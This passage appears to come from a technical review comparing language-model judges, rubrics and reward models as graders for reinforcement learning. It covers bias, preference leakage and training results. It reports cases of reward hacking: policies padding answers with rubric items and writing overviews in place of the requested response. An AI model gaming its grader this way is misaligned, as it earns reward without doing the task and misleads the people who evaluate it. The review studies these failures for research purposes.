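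### Agreement with people

In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 and human labellers preferred the same summary from a pair. The largest version of the model matched the human choice 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. They compared the top figure with an estimate that human labellers agree with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison favours the model, because they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller expressed high confidence.

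More recent models do not clearly do better on a narrower task. In 2025, Gehrmann asked several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the content of a summary was attributable to the article it summarised. Given the same instructions as human raters, the models were 70% to 74% accurate on 7,793 examples in several languages. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be cases on which people differ. Disagreement among raters does not explain all of the errors, however, because an older model trained on such ratings produced scores that correlated better with the human labels (0.59) than those of the best general-purpose judge (0.50). The trained model may have gained some of that advantage by learning the raters' habits.

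GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time. If each matched the human labels in about 72% of cases and their errors were independent, they would agree only about 60% of the time. They must therefore make most of their errors on the same cases, so a developer who trains with one and checks the result with the other would miss many of the problems that the first judge missed.

On more open-ended responses, two strong judges can disagree almost completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small Qwen model separately for each of several domains, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges were not told which model had written which answer. On writing tasks, both almost always chose the trained model. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose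 it in 90%. A researcher using only one of these judges would have reported a clear result without seeing the disagreement.

How closely a judge agrees with people depends on the task and on what the judge has to decide. A judge's accuracy on summaries is poor evidence about its accuracy on medical advice. Two judges can also agree closely without being right.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if the order of the responses affects its choice. Lee and colleagues measured this in PaLM 2 by swapping the order of two summaries and counting how often the model chose the same position both times, which means it chose a different summary each time.

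| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First, in 94% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second, in 91% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second, in 99% |

A judge choosing at random would pick the same position in 50% of pairs, so the smallest model's 56% does not by itself prove a bias. The last column shows the bias, because random choices would favour each position equally. The direction of the bias also differed between models of the same family, so a correction for one judge may be wrong for another.

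Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, stops the policy from being rewarded for a response's position, but it does not recover the correct choice. If a judge gives whichever response comes first a probability of 0.9, both responses average 0.5 and the pair contributes no information. Averaging also requires two verdicts per pair. Pointwise grading avoids position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time.

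These models date from 2023, so their percentages should not be applied to current judges. The test requires only asking the judge again with the responses swapped.

### Length and added content

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. Human labels can contain the same bias, so a judge's labels need to be compared with human ones. Lee and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on PaLM 2's choices and another with a reward model based on human choices. The first policy's summaries averaged 164 characters and the second's 161, compared with 132 for the starting model. Human raters preferred the two policies' summaries to the starting model's in 71% and 73% of comparisons, respectively. After a statistical adjustment for length, these figures fell to 59% and 61%. In this experiment, the judge's labels encouraged length about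 as much as human labels did.

A rubric can reward extra text indirectly, because each added topic can satisfy another criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. It compared the standard weighted sum with two alternatives. One grouped the original criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. The other also rewrote each group as a single description ending in a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

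| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Groups with a cancelling condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | about +1 | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. By that standard, the weighted sum did not penalise deleting the most important advice, but it substantially rewarded mentioning something without discussing it. Even if the judge checked each criterion correctly, the reward measured how many items on the list appeared in the answer, not whether the answer was good for the patient. Policies trained on such a reward can learn to exploit the difference.

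Grouping removed the points for naming an item, and the cancelling conditions added a substantial penalty for the unnecessary test. Neither change heavily penalized deleting the key recommendation. A rubric needs a large enough penalty for the most serious failure, whatever method combines the criteria.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing above equally good writing from another model. Its effect on training depends on where the responses come from. In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus the judge gives them all equally disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. In a dataset with responses from many models, the bonus does not cancel, and the labels will favour the distinctive features of the judge's own style. Even in GRPO, some responses may resemble the judge's writing more than others,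 and training can then push the policy towards that style.

Training can improve a policy even when the judge is the same model as the starting policy. Lee and colleagues used identical parameters for both in a helpful dialogue task, and human raters preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's in 66% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, and argue that language models are often better at recognising a good response than at writing one. Neither study measures self-preference, because the judge was not comparing its own responses with another model's.

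A judge may also miss the same faults as the training grader if both belong to one model family. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a judge from the training grader's family reported a smaller decline in a medical policy's answers than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Even before training, on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria, the same-family judge passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. This gap could come from blind spots shared with the grader or from a more lenient judge, and human verdicts on the same answers would be needed to tell which.

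### Sensitivity to the prompt

Lee and colleagues gave the same judge differently worded instructions and measured its agreement with people on three tasks. In the detailed instructions they defined qualities such as accuracy and coverage, while in the short ones they only asked which response was better. They asked the judge to reason before choosing in some versions and included worked examples in others.

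| Instructions | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

Each task had a different best prompt. Reasoning helped in all three tasks when the instructions were short, and examples helped only with harmlessness. Most of the differences are a point or two, small enough that picking the best of several prompts on the same data will overstate its advantage. The drop of almost eight points with eight examples is less likely to be noise.

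Asking the judge to reason several times and averaging the results also did not help. With 16 samples at the highest randomness tested, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. Lee and colleagues suspected that sampling produced worse reasoning than always taking the most likely next token. Judges trained specifically to reason may behave differently, so the result does not rule out this kind of averaging, but it is a reason to test it first.

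The wording of a prompt can also change what the judge measures, for example by telling it to prefer short answers. Two experiments that use the same judge model may therefore grade by quite different criteria. A reader needs to see the full prompt, including any rubric or examples, to know what the policy was rewarded for.

### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Developers first used judges in training mainly to replace human labellers. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which gives a language model a written list of principles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the model uses these principles to criticise responses and to supply preferences between them, which reduces the need for human labels of harmful content. Lee and colleagues note that the reward model in that work learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. The experiment therefore could not show how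 well AI preferences would work alone.

The wider approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. The rest of the pipeline, including the reward model and the training algorithm, can stay the same. The policy then learns the judge's preferences, including any systematic differences from human preferences.

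Lee and colleagues directly compared policies trained with AI labels and human labels, which the first work on Constitutional AI had not done. Human raters found no significant difference between the two on summaries or helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of responses harmless after training with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% from the starting model. For summaries, combining AI and human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. The experiments used small PaLM 2 policies in 2023, and the harmlessness rating did not measure whether a response was also useful.

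### Three routes from the judge to the policy

A developer can have a judge label pairs of responses once, then train the policy on those labels with DPO. This is the simplest method, and other developers can reuse the labels. But the responses stay fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may develop faults that none of the labelled pairs contain.

Developers can also train a reward model on the judge's labels and use it to score the policy's new responses. Lee and colleagues call this the canonical form of RLAIF. The reward model takes little compute to run, but it was trained on responses written before reinforcement learning began. They describe it as becoming "stale" when the policy's responses start to differ from those. Updating it requires labelling new responses and training the reward model again.

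The judge can also grade every response during training, with no reward model between it and the policy. Its grades then reflect the policy's current behaviour, and the developer can edit the judge's instructions between runs. But training must wait for the grades, and any weakness in the judge's prompt affects the policy directly.

Lee and colleagues compared the last two routes on summaries, using the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge for both. Human raters preferred the policy that the judge had scored directly to the one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjustment for length. The direct route may have won because it avoided errors that the reward model added or because the judge did not become stale. It may also have won because the judge gave scores from 1 to 10 on that route but compared pairs to label the reward model's data, and this small judge had severe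 position bias in comparisons. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of direct grading from that of pointwise scores.

Guo and colleagues compared all three routes in 2024, though with different sources of labels. They trained four summarisation policies, one each with online DPO using a judge, ordinary DPO on human labels, a reward model trained on AI labels, and a reward model trained on human labels. Human raters chose the online DPO policy's summary as the best in 58% of cases. The other three won 7%, 3% and 6%, in the order listed, and the rest were ties.

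Because the training algorithms also differed, Guo and colleagues ran another test in which online DPO used the AI-labelled reward model instead of the judge. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained directly by the judge. This is better evidence that the grader mattered, but it does not show that judges are better than reward models of the same size. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, and the procedure Guo and colleagues followed builds reward models from the smallest version.

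The size of the judge made a large difference. With the largest judge, online DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on a fixed set of human labels in 82% of comparisons. With the two smaller judges, it won only 47% and 36%. Grading fresh responses therefore did not make up for a weak judge. A weak judge could still be useful, since policies trained with even the smallest one beat the starting model 82% of the time.

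### Cost and current practice

Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would cost $0.06 per comparison at 2023 prices, including a short explanation and a second verdict with the two responses in reverse order. They estimated human labelling at $0.67 per comparison, excluding the cost of training labellers. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 pairs in the human preference dataset they used would cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people.

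Grading during training can remove much of that saving. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 comparisons to change a policy's behaviour visibly, which would cost about $15,000 at the same price. Their summarisation runs continued for about six times as long and would cost about $92,000, more than having people label the fixed dataset once. Prices have changed since 2023, but grading during training still needs new labels for every run, while a fixed dataset needs only one set.

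Rubrics can multiply the number of requests to the judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each criterion, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sampled 8 responses to each of 64 prompts at every step for 300 steps, or 153,600 responses in total. Checking 12 criteria separately for each response would take more than 1.8 million requests.

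Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost of running a judge. The rubric judge in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter one, and it checks all the criteria in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, so they don't have to pay for a larger external one. These savings reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the task, because a small judge may miss errors that a larger one would catch.

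Developers may be able to use the most expensive judges only occasionally. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert that can use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before it grades a research plan. As an upper limit for comparison, the paper trains Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on those scores, an approach it calls "not practically tractable" for ordinary training. The proposed method uses Haiku as both the policy and the regular grader, and gives the grader written feedback from Opus on a smaller number of responses. This uses the judge's reasons, which a conventional reward model trained on preferences would discard.

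In some recent company research, judge models grade responses directly during training. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GPT-4o mini to score 16 responses to each prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which includes work from an internship at ByteDance, trained policies on verdicts from Doubao-mini. Both projects used open Qwen models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how AI companies train the models they release.

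## Training the same model with each kind of grader

Researchers can compare graders directly by training copies of one policy, each with a different grader, and testing the resulting policies. But a judge and a reward model usually differ in other ways too. The judge may be several times larger, may have learned from reference answers, or may compare responses that the reward model scores one at a time. If the policy trained with the judge does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

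### Requirements for a fair comparison

The copies should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and number of sampled responses. The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already writes at least occasionally. The copies can change by different amounts over the same number of steps, so it also helps to compare them at several points during training.

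Researchers should compare graders of the same size or state the difference in size, which was large in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Training data can matter as much as size. A judge trained on the policy's own responses has an advantage that researchers could also have given a reward model. The cleanest design would train both a scalar reward model and a judge from the same base model on the same labels.

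The evaluator should be unrelated to either grader. A win rate alone is not enough, because a policy can win more comparisons by being more accurate, writing more, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Researchers therefore also need to measure response length, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, factual errors, the variety among several responses to one prompt, and how often the policy agrees with a user who is wrong.

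### Preference leakage

An evaluator can favour one policy because of how that policy was trained. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the model that supplies a policy's training data is related to the evaluator. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The policy picks up features of the data-supplying model's style, and the evaluator scores these features highly even when they do not improve the answer. This differs from self-preference because the evaluator is not grading its own writing.

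To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. For a policy trained on model i's answers, let W(i, i) be its win rate when model i judges and W(i, j) its win rate when model j judges. The policy's relative advantage with its own teacher is

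[W(i, i) − A] / A, where A = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

The leakage score for a pair of models is the average of this quantity over their two policies. If the two policies are equally good, but each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, then A is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means the two judges agreed about the policies, which would also happen if they shared a bias.

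These policies learned by imitating complete answers, so they could easily copy a style. Training on a grader's choices leaks much less. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, had it write pairs of responses, and trained it with DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between them. The score fell to 5.2%. In the symmetrical example, a policy with that score wins 52.6% of comparisons when its own grader evaluates them and 47.4% when the other does. Leakage of this size could reverse a close result but not explain a large difference. The test covered only one pair of graders and a fixed set of responses, and reinforcement learning against a judge may let the policy adapt more fully to the judge's preferences.

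Evaluating with a model related to the teacher, instead of the teacher itself, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the imitation-trained policies, leakage was 8.9% when the evaluators were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were more distant, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When a separate model rewrote the responses in a neutral style before evaluation, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

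### Mathematics without reference answers

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with several reward models and judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) includes the study as one part of a larger project at Meta. The training set contained 3,000 problems whose answers a simple rule cannot reliably check, such as finding all real polynomials p that satisfy p(x² + 1) = p(x)² + 1.

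The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and the grader scored them without seeing a reference answer. Reward models gave their usual score, while judges reasoned first and then answered 1 for a correct response or 0 for an incorrect one. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the policies on five mathematics competitions, averaging 16 attempts at each, and on physics problems, which the policies' own training prompts did not include. Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning, and they tested some policies in both modes.

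| Grader | Kind | Parameters | Mathematics, with reasoning | Mathematics, without reasoning | Physics, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM | Reward model | 8B | 29.8 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Reward model | 8B | 36.0 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-RM | Reward model | 7B | 36.1 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Prompted judge | 8B | 35.7 | – | 15.7 |
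| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 1.7B | 38.8 | – | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 32B | 41.9 | – | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted judge | 120B | 41.3 | – | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, further trained | Trained judge | 32B | 43.4 | 31.3 | 18.8 |

The trained judge produced a policy that scored 7.4 points higher in mathematics than Skywork's, but the two graders differ in family, size and training. The intermediate rows help separate the effects of these differences. Replacing Skywork with Qwen3-1.7B as a judge adds 2.9 points, even though it is less than a quarter of Skywork's size. Moving to the 32-billion-parameter judge adds another 3.0, and training that judge adds 1.5.

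The first step also changes the model family, so it does not isolate the effect of using a judge either. Skywork-Reward-V2 is based on Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model, prompted as a judge, gave 35.7, compared with 36.0 for the reward model, so the kind of grader made no visible difference when size and base model were matched. Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily for competition mathematics, so the Qwen judges may have succeeded more because of their skill at the problems than because of the format of their verdicts.

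A comparison on a larger policy is more favourable to judges. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.7 to 61.8 when it was trained with itself as the judge, but fell to 55.0 with Athene-RM and 55.9 with AceMath-RM. The three graders are about the same size. The reward models again come from other families, and Skywork, which had done better than Athene with the small policy, was not tested here.

Training made the 32-billion-parameter judge more accurate partly by giving it information from reference answers that the reward models lacked. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled responses from the policy, and gpt-oss-120b, which could see the reference answers, marked each response correct or incorrect. The judge then learned to predict 18,774 of these labels without seeing the reference answers, and it graded the policy without them too.

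Training the judge helped only when it was trained on the policy's own responses. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same judge on responses from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B instead, the policy scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 it reached with the untrained judge. The study did not include a scalar reward model trained on the same 18,774 labels, which would have shown how much the written reasoning adds.

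The gap between Skywork and the trained judge was wider, at 14 points, when the policies answered without a long stretch of reasoning, which was also how they had been trained. One possible reason is that training with the judge led the policy to work through more of the problem within its answer. Response lengths would help test that explanation, but the paper does not report them.

The physics results are less clear. The two large prompted judges, which did well in mathematics, trained slightly worse physics policies than Skywork did. The trained judge produced the best physics policy, but its training had included physics problems. OpenAI's o3 decided whether the physics answers matched the references, a narrow task on which it seems reliable. Aggarwal and colleagues compared o3 with human labels in 168 cases where it disagreed with a rule-based checker, and the labels supported o3 in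 94% of them.

Rules remain useful when answers are easy to check. On a separate set of easy-to-check problems, a policy trained with a rule that compared final answers with references scored 39.6. Policies trained with Skywork and the trained judge, neither of which used references, scored 37.3 and 41.2. On the harder problems, the policy trained with the same rule scored only 35.7, probably because the rule rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. The judge's advantage over the rule was much larger on these problems.

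### Instructions with several requirements

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares several graders on requests that have no single correct answer but contain requirements a reader can check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and each grader scored both. For each grader, the experimenters kept the 40% of pairs with the greatest difference in that grader's scores and trained the Qwen model on them with DPO.

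Two of the graders were reward models, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. The others all used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, in three different ways:

- The plain judge gave each response an overall score from 0 to 100, and the experimenters averaged 25 such scores.
- The fixed-criteria judge scored the four qualities used in UltraFeedback, such as truthfulness and helpfulness.
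- The checklist judge scored each item of a rubric written for that prompt, which the paper calls a checklist. Where a program could check an item exactly, its result counted for half of that item's score.

To write the checklists, the experimenters had small models write answers of varying quality to each prompt, and had Qwen2.5-72B list the ways an answer could fail.

| Grader | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
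|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Plain judge, 72B | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Fixed-criteria judge, 72B | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Checklist judge, 72B | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

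The first three tests measure instruction following. IFEval uses programs to check exact requirements, such as including a keyword, while InFoBench and FollowBench cover more open-ended ones. Training with the plain judge made the policy worse on all three, even though it was the largest grader. Training with the same judge model and a checklist raised the policy's score by 6.0 points on InFoBench and 1.8 on FollowBench, and left its strict IFEval score unchanged. The two graders therefore differ mainly in what the judge had to check, and partly in the use of programs.

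The plain judge may have done so badly because it failed to separate some good responses from bad ones. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments from several languages. Skywork-Reward, the reward model, scored them 25.5 and 0, but it exaggerated a small difference in quality elsewhere. It scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" 33.1 and 8.0, whereas the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Because DPO used only the pairs with the largest score gaps, a grader that exaggerated small differences could fill the training set with such pairs.

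Training with either reward model improved the policy's results on InFoBench but worsened them on FollowBench and on the exact requirements of IFEval. After training with Skywork-Reward, the policy's strict IFEval score fell by 4.5 points, but its score rose slightly under a looser criterion that ignores minor features such as extra formatting. The policy may have still done what users asked but added introductions or decoration that broke the exact requirements.

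The checklist had an advantage because its rewards resembled the tests. It used programs to check exact requirements, as IFEval does, and InFoBench also measures the share of requirements a response meets. The results also depended on how the checklists were written. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them from the prompt alone, without any failed answers, the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5 and the FollowBench score stayed at 82.5, although the InFoBench score still improved.

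Even good checklists did not prevent reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The experimenters reduced this by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. Grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training each policy on the resulting pairs took about three hours.

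### Win rates on general chat

The checklist paper's title is too broad for its results on general chat. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares each policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward did best on both, narrowly on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

Part of that margin is due to length. Skywork-Reward raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, a gain of 11.3 points, but the gain was only 5.3 points after adjusting for length. Preference leakage may also have contributed, because GPT-4 had labelled some of Skywork-Reward's training pairs, directly or through an earlier reward model, and these tests usually rely on GPT-4-class evaluators. It is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the relationship is indirect and the leakage that Li and colleagues measured after DPO was much smaller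 than 11.3 points.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared graders on chat, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 WildChat prompts. According to the detailed results, the judge in these experiments was the policy's own starting model, although Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a web summary of the work, labels its chart of chat results with the name of the trained 32-billion-parameter model. The judge compared every pair of responses in both orders and scored both responses from 0 to 10 each time. Each response's average score became its reward.

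| Policy and grader | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| – Athene-RM, 8B | 38.0 | 42.6 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| – Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 43.0 | 47.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| – Qwen3-1.7B, judging pairs | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| – Qwen3-1.7B, judging one response at a time | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
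| Qwen3-8B, before training | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| – Athene-RM, 8B | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| – Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| – Qwen3-8B, judging pairs | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The small policy scored 49.2 on AlpacaEval when trained with the pairwise judge and 47.2 when trained with Skywork, and the gap narrowed after adjustment for length. The judge's lead on hard prompts is more convincing because the reported error ranges do not overlap.

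The lead depended on comparing pairs. When the same judge scored one response at a time, as a reward model does, the policy trained with it did worse than the one trained with Skywork on every measure except creative writing. In the small-policy result, the much smaller judge beat the reward model by doing far more computation for each score. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts, each with written reasoning, while the reward model gives eight quick scores.

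In the Qwen3-8B experiment, which used graders of matching size, the model trained with the judge scored highest in every column. On hard prompts, it led the model trained with the better reward model by 6.3 points. On AlpacaEval, its lead over the model trained with Athene was 5.9 points before adjusting for length and 0.5 after. The judge was instructed not to let length influence its verdict, but this may not have been enough. Arena-Hard win rates also need caution, because a policy can raise them by exploiting the evaluator.

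GPT-4o evaluated the AlpacaEval answers and GPT-4.1 evaluated the Arena-Hard ones. Neither was a grader in training, and the judges used in training came from a different model family. There is no strong reason to think that any leakage favoured those judges.

### Creative writing

On Arena-Hard's creative prompts, the small policy scored 14.7 after training with the pairwise judge and 8.4 after training with Skywork. Training with Athene, the other reward model, produced the highest score, 15.8, but its lead over the judge is within the margin of error. The gap between the two reward models was larger than the gap between Athene and the judge, so comparing a judge with only one reward model can be misleading. Athene's strong result was also narrow, because training with it made the same policy worse at mathematics and on hard prompts.

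Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared the two kinds of grader by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. One grader was a reward model trained on about 6,300 ranked pairs of greetings. To produce the rankings, language models argued for and against each greeting, and another model gave the verdict. The other grader was a judge that marked each greeting good or bad. To improve the judge's prompt, a second model repeatedly wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and the prompt was revised whenever the judge made a mistake.

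Trained human evaluators, organisationally separate from the research team, then rated the greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities. A greeting counted as acceptable if its weighted average score was at least 2.

| Training | Acceptable, common occasions | Acceptable, other occasions | Average creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.6% | 53.8% | 1.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.37 |
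| Judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.65 |
| Reward model only | Training did not converge | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.35 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better grader because it produced the best policy and needed less preparation. But the judge's best policy started from the original model, while the reward model's only successful policy started from the fine-tuned model. Among policies that started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model's did slightly better than the judge's. The rounding of the percentages suggests that each test used about 500 greetings, and chance could easily produce gaps of 1.0 and 1.6 points in samples of that size.

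The yes-or-no reward may explain why the judge added little after fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, the judge approved 92.6% of the fine-tuned policy's greetings for common occasions. If its verdicts are independent, all the greetings in a group of eight pass 54% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from that group because the rewards are identical. The judge approved only 56% of the original model's greetings, so all eight would pass just 1% of the time. A scalar reward model can still give different scores to greetings that a judge would call good. The judge was also lenient. On a set labelled by how often users clicked on and copied each greeting, it approved 98% of the good ones but also about 27% of the poor ones.

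The reward model failed to train the original policy, which is a practical point in the judge's favour, but this was only one setup, and different settings might have worked. The human scores are stronger evidence about what the judge-trained policy learned. Creativity rose more than any other quality, from 1.96 to 2.65, so training improved more than the correctness of the greetings.

The same experiment illustrates the risk of evaluating a policy with the grader used to train it. The judge approved 96.0% of the greetings from each of the two policies that had begun with fine-tuning. The debating system, which had supplied the reward model's labels, approved 92.2% from the reward model's policy and 89.6% from the judge's, a gap of 2.6 points. When the two policies are compared, each evaluator's scores were more favourable to the one trained on its own judgments than the other evaluator's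 scores were. Human ratings put the reward model's policy 1.6 points ahead, between the two evaluators' results.

### A small scorer with reference answers

When reference answers are available, a reward model can be much smaller than any of these judges. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters. Given a reference answer and a new answer, it predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to 0–1. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers instead of pairs.

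The PrefBERT study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of two sizes on a mixture of explanations, general instructions and long-form writing. It compared rewards from PrefBERT with rewards from GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and ROUGE-L, an older measure that counts overlapping words. GPT-4 then rated the policies' answers from 1 to 5.

| Grader | Average rating, 3B policy | Rated 4 or higher, 3B policy | Average rating, 1.5B policy |
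|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.59 | 53.2% | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 40.7% | 2.62 |
| PrefBERT, 150M | 3.98 | 70.7% | 3.74 |
| GRM, 3B | 3.99 | 71.6% | 3.79 |

On average, PrefBERT almost matched a reward model 20 times its size, but results differed by task. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, GRM did better on explanations (4.29 to 4.09) and PrefBERT did better on long-form writing (3.54 to 3.37). Training with ROUGE-L made both policies worse, so a reference answer does not help much if the grader only compares wording.

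Human evaluation found that policies trained with GRM were often verbose, which may have inflated their ratings from GPT-4. GRM was also trained on the Skywork data, which includes direct and indirect GPT-4 labels, and leakage from those labels could have inflated the ratings too. Either effect would make PrefBERT's near-tie more impressive. The experiment shows that a reward model can be useful and take little compute, but it did not train with a judge, so it does not show that a reward model is better than one. It also covers only prompts for which developers already have a good answer.

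### Measured and unmeasured behaviour

Researchers in these experiments mostly measured task success and preference in comparisons. They paid much less attention to other changes in the policies' behaviour.

| Behaviour | After training with a reward model | After training with a prompted judge | After training with a checklist or trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, from 35.2 | 29.8 to 36.1 | 35.7 to 41.9 | 43.4 (trained judge) |
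| Exact instructions on IFEval, from 72.5 | 68.0 to 70.2 | 68.9 to 69.1 | 72.6 (checklist) |
| Open-ended requirements on InFoBench, from 78.1 | 82.0 to 83.5 | 76.1 to 80.0 | 84.1 (checklist) |
| Creativity of greetings, from 2.37 after fine-tuning | 2.42 | 2.35 | Not measured |
| Length | Verbose with GRM, according to human evaluation | Only indirect signs, from adjusted win rates | Only indirect signs, from adjusted win rates |
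| Variety | Not measured | Not measured between responses; token choices became more random in one run | Not measured |
| Factual errors | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Refusals | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

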